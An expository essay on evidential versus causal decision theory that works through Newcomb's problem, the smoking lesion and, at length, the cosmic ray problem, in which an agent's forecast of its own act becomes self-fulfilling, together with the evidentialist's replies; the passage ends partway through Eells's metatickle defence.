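# The cosmic ray problem for evidential decision theory and the infra-Bayesian answer

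## How evidential decision theory rates an act

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility given that the agent performs it. An act therefore rates well when performing it would be evidence of good results, whether or not it causes them. Richard Jeffrey set out the classic version in *The Logic of Decision* in 1965. Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), took shape in the 1970s, when several philosophers concluded that a rational agent should consider only what its acts would cause. EDT requires the agent to assign a probability to performing the act it is considering, while CDT can do without one. The cosmic ray problem is an objection to EDT that depends on this requirement.

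### Acts, outcomes, utility and credence

In *Evidential Decision Theory*, a short book defending the theory, Ahmed compares this kind of decision theory to a machine. Its inputs are the agent's beliefs and desires, and its output is a recommendation about what the agent ought to do, not a prediction of what it will do.

An act is something the agent can do at the moment of choice, such as studying tonight or going out. An outcome is a way things might turn out, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) makes this exact by requiring that if the agent prefers one possible course of the world to another, the two belong to different outcomes. An outcome's utility is a number for how much the agent wants it. The zero point and unit of utility are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit,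 so a utility of −2 means nothing alone, and only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful.

Credence is the agent's confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 1. Ahmed represents every way the world might be as a point in a rectangle of area 1. The agent's credence that it rains in Tokyo on New Year's Day, for example, is the area covered by the points at which it does. If two propositions cannot both be true, their areas do not overlap, so the agent's credence that one or the other is true is the sum of its credences in each. An agent can have a credence without a record of past cases. In 2011 a punter could have a credence that the horse Red Cadeaux would win the Melbourne Cup, although the horse had never run in it. An agent can likewise have a credence in a proposition such as "I will study tonight".

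### The evidential formula

Write P(o | a) for the agent's credence in outcome o on the supposition that it performs act a, and U(o) for the utility of o. The evidential value of the act is

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

where the sum runs over all the outcomes. Each utility counts in proportion to how likely its outcome is given the act, and the agent picks an act for which V is highest.

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* works through the case of a student who wonders whether to study for an exam. She would like to pass and she would like a pleasant evening. Her utilities, and her credences given each act, are these:

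| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | utility 1, credence 0.9 | utility −8, credence 0.1 |
| She skips studying | utility 5, credence 0.2 | utility −2, credence 0.8 |

So

V(study) = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−8) = 0.1

V(skip) = 0.2 · 5 + 0.8 · (−2) = −0.6

and she should study. The conditional credences do all the work here. Suppose she used a single credence in passing for both rows. Then skipping would come out ahead whatever that credence was, by somewhere between 4 and 6 units, because she prefers the free evening if she passes and also prefers it if she fails. That reasoning is plainly bad, and the formula blocks it by letting the chance of passing differ from one act to the other.

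Decision theorists also call V(a) the news value of the act, since it measures how glad the agent would be to hear that it was going to perform a. Ahmed summarizes EDT as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do."

### The causal rule and Newcomb's problem

An act can be good news without causing anything good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, that is evidence that the next will too, although the first toss has no influence on the second. P(o | a) reflects this kind of evidence just as it reflects the act's effects.

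Causal decision theorists therefore put something else in its place. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, have the agent ask, for each act, what would happen if it performed that act. The causal value of an act is then

C(a) = Σₒ P(a > o) · U(o)

where a > o stands for "if the agent were to do a, o would come about". The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the idea to a letter that Robert Stalnaker wrote to David Lewis in 1972.

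The two formulas correspond to two ways of supposing something. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates them with an example from the Second World War. If one asks what would have happened had Germany built nuclear weapons in 1944, the natural answer is that Hitler would have used them. But if one adds to one's current beliefs the claim that Germany did have such weapons in 1944, the conclusion is that something, perhaps sabotage, must have stopped him, because he did not use them. EDT relies on the second kind of supposition, in which the agent keeps the rest of its beliefs as far as it can and looks for an explanation that makes the new claim fit. Under CDT, the agent holds the past fixed and works out what would follow.

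Isaacs and Levinstein give a version of the contrast that shows exactly where the rules differ. Let k range over the possible states of everything the act does not influence, such as facts already settled before the choice, and let V(a & k) be the expected utility of doing a when k holds. Then

V(a) = Σₖ P(k | a) · V(a & k)

C(a) = Σₖ P(k) · V(a & k)

Causal decision theory differs only in replacing P(k | a) with P(k), so a causal agent, unlike an evidential one, does not revise its view of the settled facts in light of the act it is considering. This makes no difference in most everyday choices, because the act is no evidence about anything outside its influence. The exam case is like this as long as studying raises the student's chances only by teaching her the material.

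Newcomb's problem is the standard case in which the rules disagree. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Nozick wrote only of "enormous confidence" in the predictor, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) points out, so any percentage is a later addition. Here we assume that the predictor is 99% accurate whichever choice the agent makes, and that utility equals dollars.

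| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The evidential values are

V(opaque box) = 0.99 · 1,000,000 + 0.01 · 0 = 990,000

V(both boxes) = 0.01 · 1,001,000 + 0.99 · 1,000 = 11,000

and an evidential agent takes the opaque box alone, by a huge margin. For the causal values, let q be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Nothing the agent does now can alter the contents, so q goes into both calculations:

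C(opaque box) = 1,000,000 · q

C(both boxes) = 1,001,000 · q + 1,000 · (1 − q) = 1,000,000 · q + 1,000

Taking both boxes wins by exactly $1,000 for every value of q, and a causal agent takes both.

The rules disagree even when the predictor is far less than 99% accurate, because V is higher for taking only the opaque box once the accuracy exceeds 0.5005. Many readers of *Scientific American* worked out this threshold themselves after Martin Gardner described the puzzle there in 1973. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) includes Nozick's survey of the first 148 letters proposing a solution. Eighty-nine writers would have taken only the opaque box, and 37 would have taken both.

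Nozick defended taking both boxes, partly with a medical example. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills people in their middle thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship. The son would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in baseball, but he reasons that choosing academia would be a sign of the gene, so he becomes an athlete. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's parentage was fixed long ago and no career can change it. He also warned that resembling a clear case is not enough to settle an unclear one, and that anyone who appeals to the parallel must also explain why the second case is less clear. *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988, first published in 1981) generalises the complaint, saying that EDT "commends an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters over which the agent has no control.

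Evidentialists defend taking only the opaque box by pointing out that agents who do so nearly always leave with $1 million, while agents who take both boxes nearly always leave with $1,000. Causal decision theorists reply that the agents who got the million were lucky that the predictor had put it in the box, and would have left with $1,000 more by taking both. Isaacs and Levinstein think EDT is mistaken, but they concede that the right choice in Newcomb's problem remains controversial and look for a counterexample elsewhere.

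### The agent's credence in its own act

So far P(o | a) has stood for credence on a supposition. Probability theory defines it as a ratio:

P(o | a) = P(o & a) / P(a)

In Ahmed's rectangle, P(a) is the area of the region in which the agent performs the act, and P(o | a) is the fraction of that region in which o also occurs. The denominator of this fraction, P(a), is the agent's credence that it will perform the act. An evidential agent that uses this definition must therefore have credences about its own choices while it is still making them, which some philosophers deny is possible. The ratio is also undefined when P(a) is zero.

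CDT has no such requirement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes, because its formula does not divide by P(a). A causal agent's expectations about its own choice can still affect the values it assigns to acts. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that thinks it equally likely to make either choice has a credence of 0.5 that the million is there. If it gives only 0.02 to taking the opaque box alone, its credence in the million falls to 0.0296. The causal values of both acts drop from about $500,000 to about $30,000, but taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more. In other cases the ranking changes as well. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a predictor who always leaves more money in whichever of two coloured boxes it did not expect the agent to pick, so the more strongly the agent expects to pick one box, the better the other looks.

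In Newcomb's problem, the evidential values stay the same when the agent's credence in taking only the opaque box changes. The probability of the million given that act is 0.495/0.5 when P(opaque box alone) is 0.5, and 0.0198/0.02 when it is 0.02. Both ratios equal 0.99. A low credence in an act a does not by itself raise or lower V(a), because V(a) depends on proportions inside the region where the agent performs a, and the size of the region cancels out.

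Those proportions have to come from somewhere, however. Newcomb's problem supplies them by decree, since the accuracy of the predictor is part of the story for each choice. Usually the agent must work them out from its own beliefs about how it might come to perform the act. Let w range over those ways. By the same kind of sum as before,

V(a) = Σ_w P(w | a) · V(a & w), where P(w | a) = P(w & a) / P(a)

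An act that the agent performs often can come about in many ordinary ways, and no single one has much effect on the act's rating. If the agent hardly ever expects to perform an act, there may be only one or two ways it could come about, so each can affect the rating much more.

In a variant of the student example, she is 99% sure she will study. She can think of just two ways she might skip. She might find that she already knows the material and pass, to which she gives a credence of 0.002, or she might lose heart and fail, to which she gives 0.008. Her credence in passing given that she skips is 0.002/0.01, or 0.2, as in the table above, so V(skip) is still −0.6. If the two small credences are swapped, her conditional credence in passing rises to 0.8 and V(skip) rises to 3.6, far above V(study). The swap moves only 0.006 of her total credence. Moving the same amount from passing to failing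 within the cases where she studies would lower V(study) from 0.1 to about 0.05.

The figure of 0.2 also means something different here. In the original case it reflected how missing an evening of work affects a student's chances. Here it reflects what sort of evening would have led this student to miss her work, so the agent is again looking for an explanation of the act, as in the wartime example. A causal agent would weigh the possibility that she already knows the material by her overall credence in it, nearly all of which concerns evenings on which she studies, while an evidential agent weighs it by its probability given that she does not study, which happens one evening in a hundred.

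That share can be large even when the possibility is remote. An agent that gives some possibility a probability of 1 in 100,000 can safely ignore it when calculating V for an act the agent fully expects to perform. But if the agent gives an act a probability of only 2 in 100,000, the same possibility may account for half of that act's value.

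## The cosmic ray problem and its self-fulfilling expectation

A cosmic ray is a fast particle from space that can flip a bit in a computer's memory when it passes through a chip. In the cosmic ray problem, an agent is nearly sure that it will not take the better of two acts. As far as it can tell, it would take that act only if a cosmic ray struck its hardware and corrupted its reasoning. Taking the better act would therefore be evidence of damage. An evidential agent counts that damage against the act and avoids it, which fulfills the agent's original expectation.

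### The agent that would pay for a reset

The earliest statement of the case seems to be a short paragraph in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a 2014 technical report by Soares and Fallenstein from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a procedure that takes an exact description of an environment and an agent inside it, and identifies the best action available to that agent. They considered EDT and rejected it.

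Soares and Fallenstein begin with the zero denominator. In a deterministic environment, the agent will perform exactly one act. If a description is accurate enough to determine that act, it gives every other act a probability of zero. V divides by the act's probability, so it is undefined for every act the agent will not perform, and the agent has nothing to compare. Soares and Fallenstein grant that making the agent unsure how it will act is a partial remedy, but they find it unsatisfactory. They use the cosmic ray case to argue that adding chance to the environment does not help much either.

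Their agent is almost certain to take a suboptimal act and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. The best act now has a small positive probability, so its evidential value is defined. But if the agent takes that act, cosmic rays have compromised it, and it would pay a significant sum to be reset. This loss can lower the best act's evidential value below that of the suboptimal act, in which case EDT recommends the wrong act.

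Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the deeper problem lies in the conditional credences. Even where these exist, they can contain "spurious correlations" between an act and whatever might lead the agent to perform it. The correlation here is statistically real, since this agent takes the best act only when rays have hit it. They call it spurious because it has no bearing on the choice, since an undamaged agent that picked the best act would not cause a ray to hit it by doing so.

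A misleading correlation of this kind does not always lead to a bad choice. In one variant, the left path has a utility of 0, the right path has −10, and a strike costs a further 1,000. An agent that expects to go left, and would go right only after a strike, rates going right at −1,010, although the causal value of going right is about −10. The agent still chooses well, because left is better on either figure. The correlation does harm only when it counts against the better act and is large enough to reverse the ranking.

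### A bill for $1,000

Soares returned to the case with Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which names it and adds dollar amounts. An agent can take either $1 or $100. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Almost anyone would take the $100. But suppose that Eve, the evidential agent in the paper, is practically certain that she will take $1. If she finds herself holding the $100, a ray must have put it there, so

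V($1) ≈ 1

V($100) ≈ 100 − 1,000 = −900

and she takes the $1. If instead she is practically certain that she will take the $100, only a ray could make her take the $1, and the values become

V($1) ≈ 1 − 1,000 = −999

V($100) ≈ 100

so she takes the $100. The sums of money, the ray and the hospital are the same in both calculations. Only Eve's forecast of her own act has changed.

This version also differs from the 2014 version, in which rays could lead the agent only to the best act. Here, a ray reverses whatever Eve was going to do, so it is just as likely to strike whether she means to take the $1 or the $100. If she conditioned on her decision instead of her act, the price of the check-up would not affect her comparison of the two options.

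The case sharpens an older point, which *Functional Decision Theory* credits to Spohn (1977), that extreme enough credences about her own act can lead an evidential agent to do anything, whatever she knows about the world. In Newcomb's problem, if Eve is certain that she will take only the opaque box, she can't assign an expected value to taking both, so she takes only the opaque box and her prediction comes true. Certainty that she will take both boxes likewise leads her to take both.

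In Newcomb's problem, forbidding certainty is enough to stop an agent's forecast of her own act from settling what she does, because the evidential values are the same at every credence short of certainty. In the cosmic ray problem, Eve's forecast can still settle what she does even if she gives both acts nonzero probability and has a definite value for each.

### Left, right and a single forecast

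A 2021 version uses simpler numbers and utilities instead of money. An agent must choose between two paths. Going right has a utility of 0.5 and going left has 0.4. Cosmic rays might flip the agent's act, in which case the utility is 0 on either path, because the agent's decisions will be corrupt from then on. The agent's credence that it will go left is 0.999. If it goes right, cosmic rays have almost certainly corrupted its decision-making.

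The simplest way to turn this into credences is to put all of the remaining 0.001 on the case in which a ray sends the agent right:

| | Credence | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Goes left, no ray | 0.999 | 0.4 |
| Goes left because of a ray | 0 | 0 |
| Goes right, no ray | 0 | 0.5 |
| Goes right because of a ray | 0.001 | 0 |

The evidential values follow from the ratio definition of conditional credence:

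V(left) = (0.999 · 0.4 + 0 · 0) / 0.999 = 0.4

V(right) = (0 · 0.5 + 0.001 · 0) / 0.001 = 0

An evidential agent goes left. A causal agent gives a ray the same probability, 0.001, whichever path it is considering, so for that agent

C(left) = 0.999 · 0.4 = 0.3996

C(right) = 0.999 · 0.5 = 0.4995

and it goes right. (An infra-Bayesian agent that starts from these same credences also goes right, though for a different reason.)

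In the story, a right turn would "almost certainly" be caused by a ray, and the table rounds this up to a probability of 1. The result does not depend on the rounding. If rays cause a share r of the agent's right turns, then V(right) = 0.5 · (1 − r), which is below 0.4 whenever r is above 0.2. An agent that attributed only a quarter of its right turns to rays would value going right at 0.375 and still go left.

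The problem requires the ray to do harm beyond changing the agent's action. If a ray only made the agent turn right, a right turn would have a utility of 0.5 whatever caused it, so V(right) would be 0.5 and the agent would go right. Every version of the problem therefore adds some further harm from the strike: a compromised machine that needs a reset, a hospital bill, or a future of corrupt decisions. The agent counts this harm against the act because the act is its evidence of the strike.

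### Two expectations that confirm themselves

So far, the figure of 0.999 has been an assumption of the example. An agent that deliberates should have some basis for it, and the obvious basis is the deliberation itself. The agent expects to go left because going right looks bad, and going right looks bad because the agent expects to go left. The following calculation, which is the author's own, separates what the agent intends from what it does so that the forecast can vary.

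Let q be the agent's credence that it will intend to go right, and let e = 0.001 be the chance that a ray flips its act, whatever it intends. There are four possibilities:

| The agent intends | Ray | The agent goes | Credence | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | Right | q(1 − e) | 0.5 |
| Right | Yes | Left | qe | 0 |
| Left | No | Left | (1 − q)(1 − e) | 0.4 |
| Left | Yes | Right | (1 − q)e | 0 |

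The agent can go right in two ways, on purpose or because of a ray, and only the first has any utility. The same is true of going left. Hence

V(right) = 0.5 · q(1 − e) / [q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e]

V(left) = 0.4 · (1 − q)(1 − e) / [(1 − q)(1 − e) + qe]

The 2021 case is the one in which q = 0. With other values of q, the results are:

| q | V(left) | V(right) | The agent goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0 | Left |
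| 0.001 | 0.400 | 0.250 | Left |
| 0.01 | 0.400 | 0.455 | Right |
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | Right |

(The last column leaves out the one time in a thousand when a ray reverses the choice.)

When q is 0.001, the agent is as likely to go right on purpose as by accident, so V(right) is half of 0.5, or 0.25. When q is 0.01, about ten in eleven of its right turns are deliberate, and going right looks better than going left. V(left) hardly changes over this range, because nearly all left turns remain deliberate. A left turn has a substantial chance of being an accident only when the agent is almost certain that it will intend to go right.

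The ranking changes at the value of q for which V(right) equals V(left). V(left) is still almost exactly 0.4 there, so V(right) must be 0.4 too, which means that four-fifths of right turns must be deliberate. In other words, the agent must think a deliberate right turn four times as likely as an accidental one:

q(1 − e) = 4 · (1 − q)e

With e = 0.001 this gives q ≈ 0.004, or 0.4%. Below that credence the agent goes left, and above it the agent goes right. The general rule, for small e, is

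q ≈ e · 0.4 / (0.5 − 0.4)

The fraction compares the agent's possible loss with its possible gain. Compared with going left, a right turn loses 0.4 if a ray caused it and gains 0.1 if the agent intended it, so it takes four deliberate right turns to make up for one accident. The closer the two paths are in utility, the higher the threshold. If going right were worth 0.41, the agent would need a credence of almost 4% in intending to go right to do so. In the hospital version, taking the $100 instead of the $1 loses Eve $901 if a ray is responsible and gains her $99 otherwise, so her credence in intending to take the $100 must be about nine times the chance of a ray.

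Now suppose the agent notices which path it rates higher and revises its forecast accordingly. If q starts at 0.2%, the agent rates left higher, so it lowers q. This makes going right look even worse, and the agent ends up sure that it will intend to go left. If q starts at 1%, the agent rates right higher, so it raises q and ends up sure that it will intend to go right. The forecast is balanced at the threshold, but any small change in q sends it towards one of the two extremes, so it can settle only at those extremes.

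An agent that settles on either "I go left" or "I go right" goes that way 999 times in 1,000, just as it expects. Its expected utility is 0.3996 if it settles on left and 0.4995 if it settles on right, but EDT gives it no reason to change its mind in either case. An agent that settled on left could not detect the problem by checking how well it predicts its own acts.

Experience does not help the first agent either. Over a million choices it would go right about 1,000 times, and each time would end in corrupted decisions and a utility of 0. If it started with no opinion about the two paths and averaged its results on each, it would get 0.4 for left and 0 for right, the same evidential values that lead it to choose left. Because it never goes right deliberately, it never gets the only evidence that could show it how an undamaged agent would do on that path.

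Making rays rarer shrinks the trap but does not remove it. If a ray strikes once in a million choices instead of once in a thousand, the threshold falls to about four in a million, and an agent with even a slight inclination to go right will escape. For an agent with no such inclination, V(right) remains 0 for any e above zero, because e cancels out of the ratio. At e = 0 the ratio becomes 0/0, the undefined value with which Soares and Fallenstein began.

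A similar circle can trap agents that reason by proof instead of by probability. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey that also contains a cosmic ray case, describes one such circle in the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. It knows its own program and searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

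The agent can end up taking the $5, although one would expect its search to fail and the agent to take the $10. The reason is the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". If a proof of this statement exists, the agent, given enough time, will find it and take the $5. The first half of the statement is then true, and so is the second half, because in standard logic an "if" sentence with a false first part is true whatever its second part. So a proof of the statement would make the statement true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if one can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then one can prove P. A proof of the statement therefore exists, and the agent acts on it once the search finds it.

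Demski and Garrabrant point out that further thought or learning will not correct this error. In their general description of such failures, which also fits the cosmic ray problem, a misleading judgement that an act is bad leads the agent to avoid it, so the agent may never receive the feedback that would correct the judgement. Taking the $10 would yield $10, so the agent's belief that it would get $0 is only technically true. By contrast, the agent that avoids the right path correctly believes that its right turns come from cosmic rays.

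### How the case differs from the smoking lesion

The traditional example against EDT is the smoking lesion. In one version, a lesion in an artery makes people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer 99% of the time. People without the lesion get lung cancer 1% of the time, and smoking does not cause cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Suppose that 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the lesion. An agent that applies these figures to itself has a 0.108 probability of avoiding cancer if it smokes and 0.892 if it does not, so V(smoke) is 109,000 and V(refrain) is 892,000. The evidential agent therefore gives up smoking, although this does nothing to protect it from cancer.

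In the smoking lesion problem, too, an act looks bad because of something it does not cause. But the correlation between smoking and the lesion comes from facts about arteries and cravings, which the agent learns from statistics about other people, and it does not depend on what the agent expects to do. If the agent becomes more confident that it will smoke, it should also become more confident that it has the lesion, but V(smoke) and V(refrain) do not change. In the cosmic ray problem, the correlation does depend on what the agent expects to do. The agent's credence in a ray is 0.001 whatever it expects, but the probability of a ray given a right turn falls from 1 when q is 0 to about 0.09 when q is 0.01, and to 0 when q is 1. An evidential agent therefore refrains from smoking whatever it expects to do, while in the cosmic ray problem two different expectations would each be self-fulfilling.

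The lesion also has a weakness as a counterexample, because the agent has to be uncertain about its own desires. Soares and Levinstein (2017) avoid it in *Cheating Death in Damascus* for this reason. If the lesion acts by making people want to smoke, an agent that notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives it no further evidence. Philosophers call this reply the tickle defence. It does not apply to a cosmic ray that flips the act after the agent has made up its mind, because there is no craving to notice beforehand.

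Soares and Levinstein use a blackmail letter instead. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor writes to her that he sent the letter only because either the rumour is false and she will pay him $1,000, or the rumour is true and she will not pay. Under EDT she should pay, because paying is evidence that the rumour is false, although it has no effect on the termites. As with the lesion, the rule linking her act to the bad news holds whatever she expects herself to do. As long as her credence that she will pay is neither 0 nor 1, paying has a value of about −$1,000 and refusing about −$1,000,000.

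## The objection, premise by premise, and the evidentialist's replies

As an argument against EDT, the cosmic ray problem has five premises:

1. A rational agent may have credences about its own acts, including the act it is about to choose.
2. The agent may be nearly sure that it will not take the better act.
3. Its remaining credence, that it will take the better act, may rest entirely on the possibility of a malfunction.
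4. An agent with these credences that follows EDT will choose the worse act.
5. A sound theory of rational choice would not lead it to do that.

If all five are true, EDT is unsound. Evidentialists can challenge each of them, though some of the challenges are much better than others.

### Whether an agent can predict its own choice

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that an agent can assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing between. On this view, usually summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction", an onlooker can predict the agent's choice, but the agent cannot predict it while deliberating. If they are right, no deliberating agent has a credence of 0.999 that it will go left, and the cosmic ray problem cannot arise.

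*Naturalizing Decision Theory* (Herrmann 2023) discusses several arguments for the thesis, including one about betting. Suppose an agent with reliable hardware is about to go right for a utility of 0.5 instead of left for 0.4. A bookmaker offers it a ticket, priced at 0.05, that pays 0.2 if it goes left. The agent should buy the ticket and go left, for a total of 0.55, however sure it had been that it would go right. So we can't infer from its willingness to buy how likely it thought it was to go left. The usual answer is that betting prices are a poor measure of credence whenever the bet affects the event. A tennis player can have a credence that she will win her next match, even if a large bet on it would make her play harder.

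Another argument is that act probabilities have no role in choosing. They cancel out of V when the problem supplies the conditional credences, as Newcomb's problem does. But in the cosmic ray problem, the agent's forecast determines what a right turn is evidence of, so its credence in its own act greatly affects V. Spohn could reply that this is a good reason to keep such credences out of decision theory.

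Levi argues that assigning probabilities to one's own choices makes the theory of choice empty. If an agent is certain that it will choose rationally, and knows which option is best, it is certain that it will not take any other. But an agent cannot regard something it is certain not to do as an option. The best option is then its only option, and advising it to choose the best is pointless. This argument depends on certainty, and an agent that allows a small chance of choosing badly keeps all its options. The agent in the cosmic ray problem is harder to classify, because it allows a small chance of *going* right but none of *choosing* to go right.

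But people commonly predict their own choices. A diner may be 95% sure that she will order the fish and still read the rest of the menu. Alan Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) defends the view that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its acts, and Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) assumes it. The case for assigning them is especially strong for a machine that knows how its hardware can fail. Herrmann requires an agent that sees itself as part of nature to reason about itself just as it reasons about everything else. "There is one chance in a thousand that a ray will send me right" is an ordinary physical prediction, and an agent barred from making it would have an incomplete picture of the world.

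Herrmann's own proposal lies between the two camps. Roughly, an agent takes itself to control a set of alternatives if its probabilities for them track how desirable it finds them. Taken literally, this would mean that the trapped agent is in control, since it assigns the higher probability to the path it finds more desirable.

An evidentialist who sides with Levi and Spohn escapes the objection, but the agent must then treat P(ray | right) as a basic judgement instead of a ratio of other credences. Since the agent assigns no probability to its own choice, the natural figure is the ordinary chance of a ray, 0.001, which gives going right a value of 0.4995. But as Huttegger explains, Jeffrey's theory differs from the standard framework in economics partly because it treats acts as propositions with probabilities, like any other propositions, so an evidentialist who gives that up is defending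 a different theory.

### The grounds for expecting to go left

Suppose an agent can predict its choice. It knows that it follows EDT, and it knows the utilities and the chance of a cosmic ray. It cannot work out from these facts alone which option it will choose, because either prediction would be self-fulfilling.

With no further evidence, the agent should take both forecasts seriously. It will then go right, because a credence of about 0.4% in a deliberate right turn is enough to make going right look better. The agent is trapped only if it begins with evidence that favours left by about 250 to 1. The utilities cannot supply that evidence, because they favour right.

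A track record could bring the agent's credence that it will intend to go right below the threshold. Suppose a landslide blocked the right path for a year, so the agent went left 300 times. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that an unbroken run of n results will end on the next trial. When the path reopens, the agent's credence that it will intend to go right is therefore 1/302, or 0.33%. This is just below the threshold, so the agent goes left again and lengthens its record.

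The evidentialist can reply that this agent has misused its record. It went left because the other path was blocked, and that path is no longer blocked. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle what the agent should expect instead. EDT's recommendation again depends on the agent's forecast, and the record is the only evidence the agent has for making it. Perhaps the agent should discount the record heavily, but even a slight discount would be enough, since the agent already goes right at an estimate of 0.5%.

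A broader defence is that any theory gives bad results when the agent's beliefs are bad. A causal agent that wrongly believes there are landmines on the right path will also go left, and nobody blames CDT for that. But that agent would discover its mistake if it looked, whereas the trapped agent's forecast is accurate, and so is its belief that its right turns come from rays.

The evidentialist's best response is that a forecast can be accurate and still be irrational to adopt. This forecast is accurate only because the agent acts on it, and the opposite forecast would have been just as accurate and led to a better result. An agent that adopts the worse of two self-fulfilling forecasts without evidence has made a mistake in its beliefs. This reply greatly narrows the objection, because being rational, following EDT and knowing the facts of the case are not enough to trap an agent. But if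 a misleading history or a designer's error has given the agent the worse forecast, EDT will keep it trapped, whereas CDT would not.

### The decision and the act

When a cosmic ray sends the agent right, the movement is more like a sneeze than a choice, so it is not clear that the agent has done anything. An evidentialist can therefore accept that the agent's credence in going right rests on the possibility of a malfunction, but deny that this credence is relevant to the choice. On this view, the agent should ask what to expect given that it *decides* to go right.

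As before, let q be the agent's credence that it will intend to go right, which we can treat as its credence in deciding to. A ray reverses the act with probability 0.001 whatever the decision is. The probability of a ray given a decision to go right is then 0.001q/q, which is 0.001 for any q above zero. Hence

V(decide right) = 0.999 · 0.5 + 0.001 · 0 = 0.4995

V(decide left) = 0.999 · 0.4 + 0.001 · 0 = 0.3996

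and the agent decides to go right. Its forecast no longer matters, because a ray that strikes after the decision is equally likely on either one.

In the standard version of the case, q is exactly zero. All of the agent's credence in going right is credence in an accident, so the probability of a ray given a decision to go right is undefined (0/0). The agent's credences in the four possible outcomes do not determine V(decide right), because none of them concerns what would happen after a decision to go right. One could assign the value by continuity, since V(decide right) is 0.4995 for every positive q, however small. Huttegger does this for acts with zero probability in a different problem. But to justify extending the value to q = 0, the agent has to rely on its knowledge of how rays and hardware behave, which is the kind of knowledge a causal decision theorist uses.

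Jeffrey distinguished decisions from acts. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains that examples like Newcomb's problem persuaded Jeffrey that the best choice is not always the act with the highest evidential value. Jeffrey therefore introduced ratifiable acts, which are, informally, acts that are optimal if chosen. To test an act *a*, the agent supposes that it has finally decided on *a* and compares the value of actually performing *a* with the value of performing each alternative. If *a* does at least as well as every alternative, it is ratifiable.

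In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent has decided to take only the opaque box, and the predictor's forecast depends on that decision. Taking both boxes at the last moment would then be worth $1,000 more, so taking only the opaque box is not ratifiable. Jeffrey's test agrees with CDT here, because taking both boxes is ratifiable.

It does not help in the cosmic ray problem, as the following values show:

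| | Value of going left | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided to go left | 0.4 | 0 |
| Having decided to go right | 0 | 0.5 |

If an agent has decided to go left and then finds itself going right, a ray must have struck it. Going right is therefore worth 0 given that decision, which makes going left ratifiable. Going right is ratifiable by the same reasoning. Jeffrey's test has the agent compare its chosen act with a slip, in which it decides on one act but performs another. The test works in Newcomb's problem because a slip is harmless there, but in the cosmic ray problem a slip is a sign of damage by a ray. A causal version of the test would have the agent ask what would happen if it went right, without assuming that a ray had made it do so. Going left is not ratifiable under that version.

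It is also easy to revise the story so that conditioning on the decision does not help. If the ray strikes during deliberation and corrupts the decision itself, the agent assigns probability 0.001 to deciding on the right path, and only because its reasoning may be damaged. V(decide right) is then 0, and the original problem recurs. The "spurious correlations" that Soares and Fallenstein blamed for that problem can affect decisions as easily as acts.

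If the agent is a machine, the evidentialist can also use a distinction from Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory for machines, between "I do B" and "my source code outputs B". If the agent's program is sound and a ray occasionally makes the hardware do B, then supposing that the agent does B mostly means supposing that a ray has struck. Supposing that the program outputs B doesn't, because a ray damages a particular chip and doesn't change what the program would produce if it ran correctly. This reply works even if the ray strikes during deliberation.

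It also makes the agent uncertain about a mathematical fact, namely what a given program outputs on a given input. Ordinary probability theory assigns every mathematical statement a probability of 0 or 1, so the agent needs a workable account of uncertainty about mathematics to compare its options. And if it has become certain that its program outputs "left", it cannot condition on the program outputting "right", because the denominator is again zero.

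### Self-knowledge and the process of deliberation

The arithmetic behind the fourth premise is correct, since 0.4 is more than 0. But an agent that examines its own beliefs and desires may not keep the credences that lead to those figures. The metatickle defence, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s, relies on this possibility.

The simple tickle defence relies on a craving or some other sensation that the agent can notice. Eells replaced the sensation with a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle. If a hidden cause can influence a rational agent's act only by influencing its beliefs and desires, then once the agent knows what these are, the act is no further evidence of the cause. In symbols, with T for the metatickle, S for the hidden state and A for the act,

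P(S | A & T) = P(S | T)

and the evidential and causal values of the act agree.

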